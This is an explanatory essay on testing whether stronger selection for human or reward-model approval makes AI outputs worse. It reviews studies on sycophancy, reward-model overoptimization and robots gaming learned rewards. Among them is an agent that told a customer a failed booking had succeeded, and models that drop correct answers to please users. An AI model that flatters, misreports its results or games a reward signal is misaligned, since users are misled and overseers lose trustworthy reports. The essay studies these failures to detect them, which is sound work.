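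Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent. The researchers compared risk with ratings in a different collection of more than half a million conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

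The pattern changed when conversations showed signs that the harm had occurred. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still received more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had made a judgement or taken an action at odds with their values received far fewer.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings for the second and third kinds of harm partly to how they identified these cases. They relied largely on expressions of regret, such as users saying that a message they had sent did not sound like them, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. People who have come to believe something false usually do not know it, so they have nothing to regret.

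For the hospital, this suggests that later approval will reveal a bad plan only if the managers find out what went wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same question. People with troubled lives may also be more grateful for any reply, which would raise the ratings of risky conversations even if users did not like the risky parts.

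The same study also tested selection directly. The researchers had a language model draft 3,600 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 that succeeded most often in a trial. They generated 32 replies to each and chose the best from larger and larger sets, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, whereas users' ratings alone had suggested a worse result. If a hospital chose its plans with a similar score, stronger selection would probably not create this fault, but it would not remove it from the drafts either.

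### Accuracy and respect

An accurate assistant may have to contradict people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or extremely sycophantic (agreeing with and flattering the user), and one had no special instructions. They first tested all four on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer.

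| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% |

Without any pressure, the four did about equally well on general knowledge, so the differences came from giving in.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. After statistical adjustment, they rated the accurate version lower than the one without special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the uninstructed one, perhaps because that version already agreed with people a great deal. People did not mark down the version that abandoned nearly all its correct answers.

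The gap is between two signals from different tasks. The discussions were about content moderation, the four-day working week and single-use plastics, which had no correct answer for the assistant to abandon. Naveed and Fain therefore cannot say whether people would have preferred the flattering assistant after seeing it get facts wrong. Their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its accuracy, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its independence. If so, a more polite tone would fix this without reducing accuracy.

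In a second experiment, 198 people drafted two short emails of complaint, received comments from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. The emails improved by an average of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, as scored by an automated grader, with no significant difference between the versions. Final emails scored 0.03 points higher with the accurate version than with no special instructions (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). Accuracy may matter little in comments on a short email, but the interval also includes a benefit of up to 0.18 points, more than half the average improvement.

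### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, waited longer to collect their second signal. They randomly assigned about 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with an assistant were asked to talk to it about personal matters twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might be bad advice, such as ending a friendship or continuing to neglect sleep.

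After each session, people rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful and understanding than the other two. They also felt better and were more inclined to follow its advice. But over the three weeks, its users reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral assistant did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. The difference seems related to how people compared the assistant with others. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic assistant.

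Users were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the flattery probably caused the drop in satisfaction. The drop was small, however, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. Several other measures showed no difference, including how understood users felt by other people and how humble they were about their own opinions. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the effect would grow or wear off.

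Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each person an assistant, so these results do not involve selection. In a separate experiment, they let 500 people try all three assistants for a few minutes each and choose one. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic assistant, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

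Together, the two experiments supply both halves of an argument that selection for approval does harm: people choose the flatterer, and the flatterer makes their social lives a little less satisfying. The halves come from different people, so the total effect has to be worked out. Letting people choose, instead of assigning assistants at random, would raise the flatterer's share from 33 to 55 per cent. If the challenging assistant has the same effect as the neutral one, average satisfaction would fall by

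0.213 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04 points

on the seven-point scale. No single user or hospital would ever notice that. It could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, especially if it went on to train its next model on their choices.

### A gap, and what causes it

Only results at different selection strengths can show that selection causes a gap. Wen and colleagues made one such comparison, between no training and some training, and found that the gap widened. Balepur and colleagues' pairs allow the same kind of comparison for reward models and an AI agent, between taking one plan and taking the better-rated of two, and selection did harm in those cases. Sharma and colleagues varied the strength over a wider range and found no substantial effect on the fault they were looking for. The other results show that approval and another signal can differ, sometimes by a lot, but not that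 selecting more strongly for approval would increase the difference.

| Study | What people or models approved | The other signal | Size of the gap | Was selection strength varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues, users | One of two plans | Users' accuracy and speed | Preferred plan more helpful in 52.0% (maths) and 55.7% (trivia) of cases | No, always two plans |
| Balepur and colleagues, reward models | One of two plans | An AI agent's accuracy and speed | Preferred plan more helpful in 35–43% of cases | Only one plan against the better-rated of two |
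| Si and colleagues | AI-written research proposals | Reviews of the finished projects | Effectiveness fell by 1.88 points, against 0.05 for human ideas | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers from models trained on approval | Correctness | Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 and 18 percentage points | Before and after training |
| OpenAI | The GPT-4o update | Expert testers' impressions | No figure | No, several changes at once |
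| Sharma and colleagues, ratings | Conversations with Claude | Signs of harm in the text | Above-average ratings for realised false beliefs, below-average for realised distortions of judgement and action | No |
| Sharma and colleagues, reward model | Replies to 360 tempting prompts | Whether the reply took over the user's judgement | No substantial change | Yes, up to the best of 32 |
| Naveed and Fain | Assistants in policy discussions | Accuracy under pressure, in a separate test | Accurate version 22 points more accurate than the uninstructed one, but 0.64 of a point lower in satisfaction | No |
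| Ibrahim and colleagues | A sycophantic assistant | Satisfaction with social life over three weeks | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | No |

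## Testing with a better but costlier signal

A hospital can find out whether stronger selection makes its plans worse if it has an evaluation it trusts more than its managers' marks. For example, two senior nurses and a doctor could take a plan through the records of a hundred patients from last winter and work out what would have happened to each. They would score the plan by the minutes it saves per patient, with deductions for anyone it would have harmed. Each replay would take a day, so the hospital could not replay four hundred drafts every time it needs a plan, but it could replay some of them once to learn how far to trust the marks.

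### Plotting results against selection strength

The test has five steps.

1. Ask the AI system for a large pool of drafts, using the normal request and settings, and keep all of them.
2. Have the managers, or the reward model that stands in for them, mark every draft.
3. Pick drafts to replay from the whole range of marks, with extra ones from the top.
4. Remove the marks, shuffle the drafts and give them to the replay team.
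5. Work out the average replay score of the winner for best-of-1, best-of-2 and so on, and plot it against selection strength.

The replay score has to be a held-back signal, one that nobody has used to train the AI system or to choose among its drafts. The team must not know the managers' marks, because if they know the managers love a plan, they may look less carefully for the patients it would hurt.

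If the curve is still rising at the number of drafts the hospital normally uses, stronger selection is still improving the plans by the replay's standard. If it has levelled off, the extra drafts bring no further improvement. If it is falling, stronger selection is making the plans worse by that standard, which is a reversal. The curve cannot show whether the replay deserves more trust than the marks, so the managers should decide that before they see the result.

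The number of drafts, n, makes an awkward horizontal axis, because going from 10 to 20 drafts changes the selection about as much as going from 100 to 200. Researchers usually convert n into a distance, the KL divergence between the selected drafts and the original mix:

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This distance is the average of ln(nFⁿ⁻¹) among the winners, where nFⁿ⁻¹ is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the chances of a draft that outranks a fraction F of all drafts. The logarithm equals ln n + (n − 1) ln F, and ln F averages −1/n among the winners, so the distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.19 for two drafts, 1.40 for ten, 3.62 for a hundred and 5.91 for a thousand.

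*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have quoted it as exact. It is accurate when the n outputs rarely include duplicates. If a system can produce only two outputs, both equally likely, the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. A hospital whose AI system keeps rewriting the same few ideas has therefore selected less strongly than the number of drafts suggests.

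Beirami and colleagues also showed that the highest-scoring of n outputs beats a fresh output on the same score at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The same limit applies to the replay score, however the draft is chosen from the n. If the replay team compares best-of-4 winners with random drafts, a win rate of 80 per cent is the best possible result.

### Every n from one pool

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering system that browses the web, gives an efficient way to find the point for best-of-n. The method is to find the highest-rated draft in every possible set of n drafts from the pool, then average the replay scores of these winners. This is less wasteful than repeatedly drawing ten drafts and replaying the winner to find the point for best-of-10, because then each set of ten yields only one replay score and the results cannot be reused for best-of-20.

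Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the N drafts in the pool from the lowest mark to the highest. The draft at rank i wins a set exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 drafts below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the average of the replay scores with these shares as weights. Four plans with invented replay scores are enough to show the calculation.

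| Rank by approval | Replay score (minutes) | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 40 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Highest | 20 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Expected replay score | | 25.0 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 |

For n = 2, the four plans form six possible pairs. The highest-rated plan wins all three pairs that include it, the second-highest wins two, the third-highest wins one and the lowest wins none. The expected score rises from 25 to 28.3 and then falls to 20, which looks like a reversal. With only four plans, this would prove nothing, because the last point depends on a single plan.

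Even with a larger pool, estimates become less reliable toward the right-hand end. If the hospital has replayed all 400 drafts in a pool, its best-of-10 estimate is about as reliable as an average of 75 separate plans, but its best-of-100 estimate is only about as reliable as an average of seven.

The weights also show which drafts to replay when the hospital cannot replay them all. The twenty highest-rated of 400 drafts have more than 99 per cent of the weight for best-of-100, but only about 40 per cent for best-of-10. A reasonable design is to replay all of the top twenty and a random 38 of the remaining 380. Each of the 38 then counts ten times, for itself and nine similar drafts. Estimating the whole curve would take the team 58 days.

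### How many plans to replay

Suppose the hospital wants a firmer answer to one question, whether the winners of best-of-100 are worse than the winners of best-of-10. It draws a fresh set of drafts for each winner and compares the two groups' average replay scores. The usual formula for the number of plans in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations of the replay score. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the hospital needs about 175 plans per group, or 350 days of replays. With only twenty plans per group, it could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations.

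Pairing reduces the number of replays needed. The hospital can test several problems at once, such as waiting times, missed appointments and lost test results, and always compare two plans for the same problem. Because some problems are easier than others, the replay scores of two such plans may correlate. If the correlation is 0.5, 88 pairs are enough, which takes 176 replays instead of 350. Replaying more plans helps more than having three teams replay the same plan, which reduces only the error in the replay and not the variation between plans.

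### Earlier curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew the best-known curves of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as the trusted signal. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected responses with the smaller models and scored those responses with the gold model. As selection strengthened, the gold score first rose and then fell.

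For best-of-n, the gain in gold score over an unselected response followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the distance and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and then used it successfully to predict results up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value of d. A curve that peaks at ten drafts would therefore be back where it started at about 740.

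That shape is a pattern from one family of experiments, and other curves can fall faster. In the three-plan example with early discharge, the average worth peaks at four drafts and is below its starting value once there are nineteen, whereas the formula would put that drop at about 34 drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Two different formulas fitted those results about equally well.

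Distance cannot show which of two methods has selected too hard, because reinforcement learning moves further than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning could typically reach a distance of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues found the two methods easier to compare when they plotted the gold score against the smaller model's own score. A hospital comparing a newly trained AI system with best-of-n could likewise put the average mark on the horizontal axis.

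In these experiments, more data and larger reward models improved the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues, whose limit on the gain from selection assumes a fixed number of comparisons, used newer models to test how the gain changes with that number. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses per request. The highest gain at any n grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this rule explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, against 57 per cent for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment does not settle the exact form.

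The main change for a hospital is that a safe n applies only to a particular reward model and the data behind it. The theory implies that the useful distance grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the useful number of drafts grows roughly in proportion to that number. With ten times as many comparisons, the hospital could usefully consider about ten times as many drafts, but the extra gain would be modest, and the hospital would have to measure its curve again.

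Neither set of experiments can replace the replay, because both used another model as the trusted signal. The curves show how far a reward model departs from its labeller. They don't measure errors in the labels themselves, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If managers prefer plans that only appear to meet their aims, a gold model that imitates the managers will score those plans higher too.

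### Checking the plans that selection favours

Robot experiments by Bakshi and Bose show why validating the marks once on ordinary drafts and then relying on them can fail, although it would take less work. In one task, a simulated arm had to open a drawer. At every step, a planner generated 256 variations on what a policy trained to copy demonstrations would do. A scorer trained on preference labels rated the variations, and the arm acted on an average weighted towards the highest-rated. When the search strongly favors high ratings, nearly all the weight goes to the variations at the top.

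Bakshi and Bose trained one scorer on 500 computer-generated labels. It picked the better recording in 88 per cent of held-out labelled pairs, but on the planner's 256 proposals its ratings correlated with the true results at only 0.07. Hard search with this scorer opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs, while giving every proposal equal weight opened it every time. A likely reason for the weak correlation is that the labelled recordings contained very different amounts of random movement, which made many pairs easy to tell apart, whereas the proposals were all variations on one competent movement.

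The usual check can also underestimate how well the scorer rates the planner's proposals. On a task with a hopping robot, the scorer's ratings of single steps in the labelled data had a correlation of 0.08 with the truth, but its ratings of the planner's proposals had a correlation of 0.66.

The researchers trained another drawer scorer on 300 pairs that one of them had labelled by eye. It was 97 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, the best of any scorer they trained. When they used it for hard search, the drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs. In a recorded run, the hand made its pulling motion about ten centimetres short of the handle.

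The trouble seems to have come from leaving 55 pairs unlabeled because the researcher had found them too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they left out the 55 close pairs, it never opened the drawer, even with the rest in true order. The close pairs matter because a planner that has already found competent movements needs a scorer that can rank close cases.

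Testing managers' marks on drafts of mixed quality has the same weakness, because it mostly shows whether managers can spot the muddled ones. The hospital should therefore test the marks on drafts that make the shortlist when it selects as strongly as usual, and test them again if it starts selecting more strongly.

Hard search sometimes helped. When the planner scored plans by their true results, its average return on the drawer task was 1,090, compared with 898 for the copied policy, so search itself was not the problem. In a window-opening task, search with a learned scorer raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Most of the robot's states in that task were unlike anything in the labelled data, even without search, so unfamiliarity alone is not a reliable warning.

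More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 labels instead of 500, hard search improved results on the drawer task but still did badly on a plate-sliding task, where the return fell from 977 to 319. Best-of-n with a scorer trained on 500 pairs did worse than a single unselected action on both tasks once n reached 16. With 2,000 pairs, it did better than the single action on both tasks at every n tested. The two methods' scorers were trained on different kinds of pairs, so the comparison is not exact, but a hospital cannot infer a safe selection strength from the number of labels alone.

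### A hundred ranked pairs

Bakshi and Bose's check on favoured plans takes a hundred comparisons. Somebody draws 100 pairs from the planner's own proposals and ranks the two members of each pair, either by eye or by the true result. If the scorer agrees on a fraction c of the pairs, and both sets of judgements are normally distributed, the correlation between them is

sin(π(c − ½)).

Agreement on 50 pairs out of 100 corresponds to a correlation of zero, 60 pairs to 0.31, and 75 pairs to 0.71. The drawer scorer's correlation of 0.07 corresponds to 52 pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 100 pairs, c is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the check can tell a good scorer from a useless one, but not a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Bakshi and Bose use the result to decide how hard the planner may search.

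Ignoring ties makes the estimated correlation too high. The two people who ranked proposals for this check called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties. Suppose the replay team ranks one proposal above the other in only 30 of 100 pairs, and the managers' marks agree with it on 24 of those. Ignoring the ties gives c = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.81. But the 30 decided pairs were the clearest ones, where agreement is easiest, so under the same normal model a correlation of only about 0.5 would produce the same figures.

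Who ranks the pairs matters even more. For the scorer trained on one researcher's labels, Bakshi and Bose calibrated the search in three ways.

| Who ranked the 100 pairs | Runs that opened the drawer |
|---|---|
| The researcher who had labelled the scorer's training data | 5 of 10 |
| The same researcher, with a correction for ties | 10 of 10 |
| The other researcher | 10 of 10 |

If the person ranking the pairs makes mistakes unrelated to the scorer's, agreement falls and the check underestimates the scorer's accuracy. Mistakes they share can raise agreement and make the scorer look more accurate than it is. For example, a scorer that has learned from a manager to overrate short timetables will agree with that manager about them. Ranking more pairs does not help, because the shared error is in every comparison. The hospital should therefore not ask the five managers whose marks trained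 its reward model to check that model. The tie correction that fixed the first researcher's calibration does not correct for a shared bias.

### When the average improves and one failure spreads

An average replay score can rise while a particular kind of bad plan becomes more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced this effect by training a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot at work. Training raised the success rate from 17.2 to 27.4 per cent, but it also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer from 14.1 to 25.0 per cent.

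When Luo and colleagues trained the robot on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not change significantly. The reward model had therefore caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of 120 trials while successes rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent.

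Two common checks would have missed this. One is to see whether success rises, and it did. The other is to see whether the reward model scores successes above failures. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85.0 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 53.9 per cent, hardly better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up only 17 per cent of the failures. In the others the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above them about 91 per cent of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average:

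0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Luo and colleagues attribute the growth to weak selection, which favours any plan or kind of outcome that scores above the average of its competitors. The reward model gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 it gave successes, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Both kinds therefore became more common, while low-scoring attempts became less common.

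Suppose 80 per cent of the hospital's drafts are muddled and get a mark of 3, 12 per cent are good and get 8, and 8 per cent send patients home early and get 7.5. Best-of-4 raises the share of good plans among those selected from 12 to 40 per cent, and the share of early-discharge plans from 8 to 19 per cent. The average replay score could easily improve. To see the problem, the hospital has to plot the share of early-discharge plans as a separate curve. It can use the same weights, scoring early-discharge plans 1 and all others 0.

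The rule also provides a check that can be run before training. Luo and colleagues run the untrained robot, label each attempt by outcome, score all the attempts, and see whether the bad outcome scores higher on average than the competing outcomes. This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the check predicted trouble, and training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other arrangements it predicted no trouble, and wrong-cube stacks disappeared after training.

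For this check, the hospital needs only ordinary drafts sorted by kind. If early-discharge drafts get higher marks than the average draft, mild selection will increase their share. This rule is exact only for weak selection, and the check will miss any kind of harm that nobody thought to sort for.

A related test applies to AI judges that read an agent's account of its work and decide whether the agent succeeded. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) count how many true failures a judge passes. In one case, a booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up, yet the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A generic judge accepted this claim, but a judge using criteria derived from labelled examples rejected it.

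On 62 customer-service cases, of which 52 were failures, the generic judge passed 9 failures and the judge with the new criteria passed 6. The difference comes from three cases, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in four. For selection, the more useful result is that six of the eight cases the better judge passed were failures, even though it passed only 12 per cent of all the failures. A hospital that carries out only the plans its judge approves should therefore ask what share of approved plans are bad, as well as what share of bad plans the judge approves.

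### False alarms and missed alarms

Several results can look like a reversal when selection is doing no harm:

- The winners' replay scores fall short of their marks, or correlate with them less closely than among all drafts. The optimizer's curse and range restriction cause this even while stronger selection is improving the plans.
- The curve drops only at its right-hand end. One or two plans may be responsible, so the hospital should draw a second pool before acting on it.
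- The replay is unfair to unfamiliar plans. Last winter's records cannot show who would have come to an evening clinic, so the team may underrate every clinic plan. If one kind of plan accounts for the whole drop, a small real trial of that kind is worth the expense.

The test can also miss real harm:

- The groups are too small. Finding no difference between two groups of twenty plans rules out only a very large effect.
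- The bad plan is too rare for the pool. If one draft in a thousand is disastrous and gets top marks, a pool of 400 will contain no such draft about two times in three.
- The curve stops too early. A test up to best-of-50 cannot reveal a reversal that begins at 200, and a hospital that uses best-of-500 needs to know about it.
- The mix of drafts has changed. If the developer has updated the AI system, or trained it on the managers' past approvals, the old pool no longer represents what it now writes.
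- Selection has reached the check itself. *WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to check the winners chosen by the first. It predicted human preferences well up to best-of-64, but the paper expected it to overrate the winners at much larger n. The same could happen to the replay if its scores begin to decide which drafts survive, or if the AI system learns which plans do well on last winter's patients.

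## Testing with several imperfect signals

The hospital could test the managers' marks against the replay of last winter's records only because it trusted the replay. Suppose it trusts no signal that much. The replay team overlooks some things, the nurses have favourites, and patients' ratings depend partly on the heating. If the signals go wrong for different reasons, the hospital can still estimate how good each one is from how closely they agree.

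It would start with a random sample of drafts, taken before anyone selects among them, and collect four signals for each draft:

1. the managers' mark (approval)
2. a mark from a panel of nurses who read the same draft
3. the replay score, which now counts as one more opinion
4. patients' discomfort ratings during a one-day trial, reversed so that a high score is good.

### Three correlations

Treat underlying value V as a hidden variable that each signal follows with some error. If V and the signals all have a standard deviation of one, then

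S = aV + e

where a is the signal's accuracy, meaning its correlation with underlying value. Assume that the errors are unrelated to value and to one another. Two signals can then correlate only because both follow V, and their correlation is the product of their accuracies. For the first three signals, r₁₂ = a₁a₂, r₁₃ = a₁a₃ and r₂₃ = a₂a₃. It follows that

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = a₁².

The hospital can calculate the left side without observing V. If the accuracies are 0.5 for approval, 0.6 for the nurse readers and 0.8 for the replay, the correlations are 0.30 between approval and the nurse readers, 0.40 between approval and the replay, and 0.48 between the nurse readers and the replay. The formula gives 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.25, and its positive square root is 0.5, the accuracy of approval. Because −0.5 is also a square root of 0.25, the hospital has to assume that at least one signal is positively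 correlated with V.

The idea that correlated scores share a hidden cause goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who used it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Nutrition researchers now use the three-signal formula, which they call the "method of triads", because nobody can observe what people really eat over a year. They compare a questionnaire, a recall of the past day's meals and a blood or urine test. For folate, *Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports correlations of 0.49 between questionnaire and recall, 0.45 between questionnaire and blood test, and 0.48 between recall and blood test. The questionnaire's accuracy is therefore √(0.49 × 0.45 / 0.48), or 0.68.

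The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, the questionnaire's accuracy for vitamin B12 was estimated at 1.10, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Its estimated accuracy for folate was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.00. The hospital would need a fairly large sample for a more precise estimate. An estimated accuracy of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.2 with 100 drafts and about 0.1 with 400.

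A larger sample does not help if two signals share an error. The managers and the nurse readers see the same pages, so both may overrate drafts with one simple rule and no exceptions. Suppose this error raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.50.

| Signal | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when managers and nurse readers share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
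| Nurse readers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Replay | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Approval now appears more accurate than it is, and the most accurate of the three signals appears the least accurate. This happens because the formula estimates accuracy from agreement, which lowers the score of the one signal that doesn't share the mistake.

Nutrition researchers often treat the formula's answer as an upper limit because the questionnaire and the recall both depend on memory. For a lower limit, they use the questionnaire's correlation with the blood test. That correlation is the questionnaire's accuracy multiplied by the blood test's accuracy, which cannot exceed 1, so it cannot be higher than the questionnaire's accuracy. By the same reasoning, approval's accuracy at the hospital is between 0.40 (its correlation with the replay) and 0.65 (the formula's answer).

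### What a fourth signal adds

Three correlations are just enough to determine three accuracies, which leaves nothing over to test the assumption of independent errors. A fourth signal provides a test. Let the one-day trial have an accuracy of 0.7. Its correlations with approval, the nurse readers and the replay are then 0.35, 0.42 and 0.56. There are three ways to divide four signals into two pairs, and in each case the product of the two correlations should be

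a₁a₂a₃a₄ = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

A shared error breaks this equality.

| Product | Independent errors | Error shared by signals 1 and 2 | Error shared by signals 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ × r₃₄ | 0.168 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| r₁₃ × r₂₄ | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.252 |
| r₁₄ × r₂₃ | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.238 |

In the second column of figures, one product stands out, but either of its two correlations could be inflated. If the managers and the nurse readers share an error, the hospital should calculate approval's accuracy without r₁₂, as the square root of r₁₃ × r₁₄ / r₃₄, which gives the correct figure of 0.5. If the replay and the trial share an error instead, the correct figure is 0.65. The four-signal check cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the hospital has to consider how each signal was produced. Here the managers and the readers are more likely to share an error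 because they judged the same pages.

In the last column, a shared error raises all three correlations among the first three signals by 0.2. This makes the products hard to tell apart, but the three-signal formula still overstates approval's accuracy, at 0.66. Even the clear difference between 0.280 and 0.168 takes about 170 drafts to detect with reasonable reliability. If the three products are equal, the hospital can rule out a large error shared by one pair of signals, but not an influence that affects all four in proportion to their accuracy.

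### Signals that come from the same place

The cheapest way to get more signals is to ask several AI systems to mark the drafts, but their marks would probably share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On average, the errors of any two judges correlated at 0.21. The number of independent judges who would provide as much statistical information is

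n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges therefore count as about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their remaining errors. On one benchmark, three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they gave only as much information as 1.4 judges with independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones and were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

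A signal partly derived from the others is even worse. Meteorologists use a similar three-measure method to estimate errors in wind data. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) leaves one weather data set out of this comparison because that data set incorporates weather-balloon readings and satellite wind estimates. Its apparent error would shrink towards zero merely because it agrees with the data it was built from. A consultant's overall score at the hospital would look accurate for the same reason if it drew on the managers' marks and the replay.

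Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from other influences that judges share, such as a liking for long answers, without an answer key. One version of their method divides the judges into three groups whose errors are independent once the hidden factors are taken into account. This version can recover several hidden factors but can't identify which one is quality. Zhao and colleagues usually pick the factor behind the strongest shared variation, and suggest using a small set of human ratings when this choice is doubtful. Their methods reduced error by up to 26.8 per cent compared with other ways of combining judges.

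The strongest factor behind a set of scores is not always the quality they were meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind many AI benchmark scores appears to be a proxy for model size. If every AI judge of hospital plans gives polished prose higher scores, polish could easily be the strongest factor in those scores. A few ratings of the same drafts by the managers might not expose this, because the managers like polish too. Ratings from people who have worked under the plans would be more useful.

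### Agreement of the right kind

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to find errors caused by the measurement method. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations among all the measures. The measures have convergent validity if different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity if measures of different traits agree less.

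To apply this, the managers could mark each draft separately for speed and safety, and the replay team could score both from the records. Suppose the managers' two marks correlate at 0.65, while their speed mark correlates with the replay's speed score at only 0.30. If the replay's speed and safety scores are nearly unrelated, the managers are probably giving both marks from one general impression, which a single overall mark would not have revealed.

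Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a comparison of this kind with 56 benchmarks and 53 AI models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. Desai and colleagues estimated how strongly sharing a concept, such as reasoning or refusal of harmful requests, and sharing a scoring format each predicted similar rankings. The coefficient for format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether an AI judge scored the benchmark, the format coefficient rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

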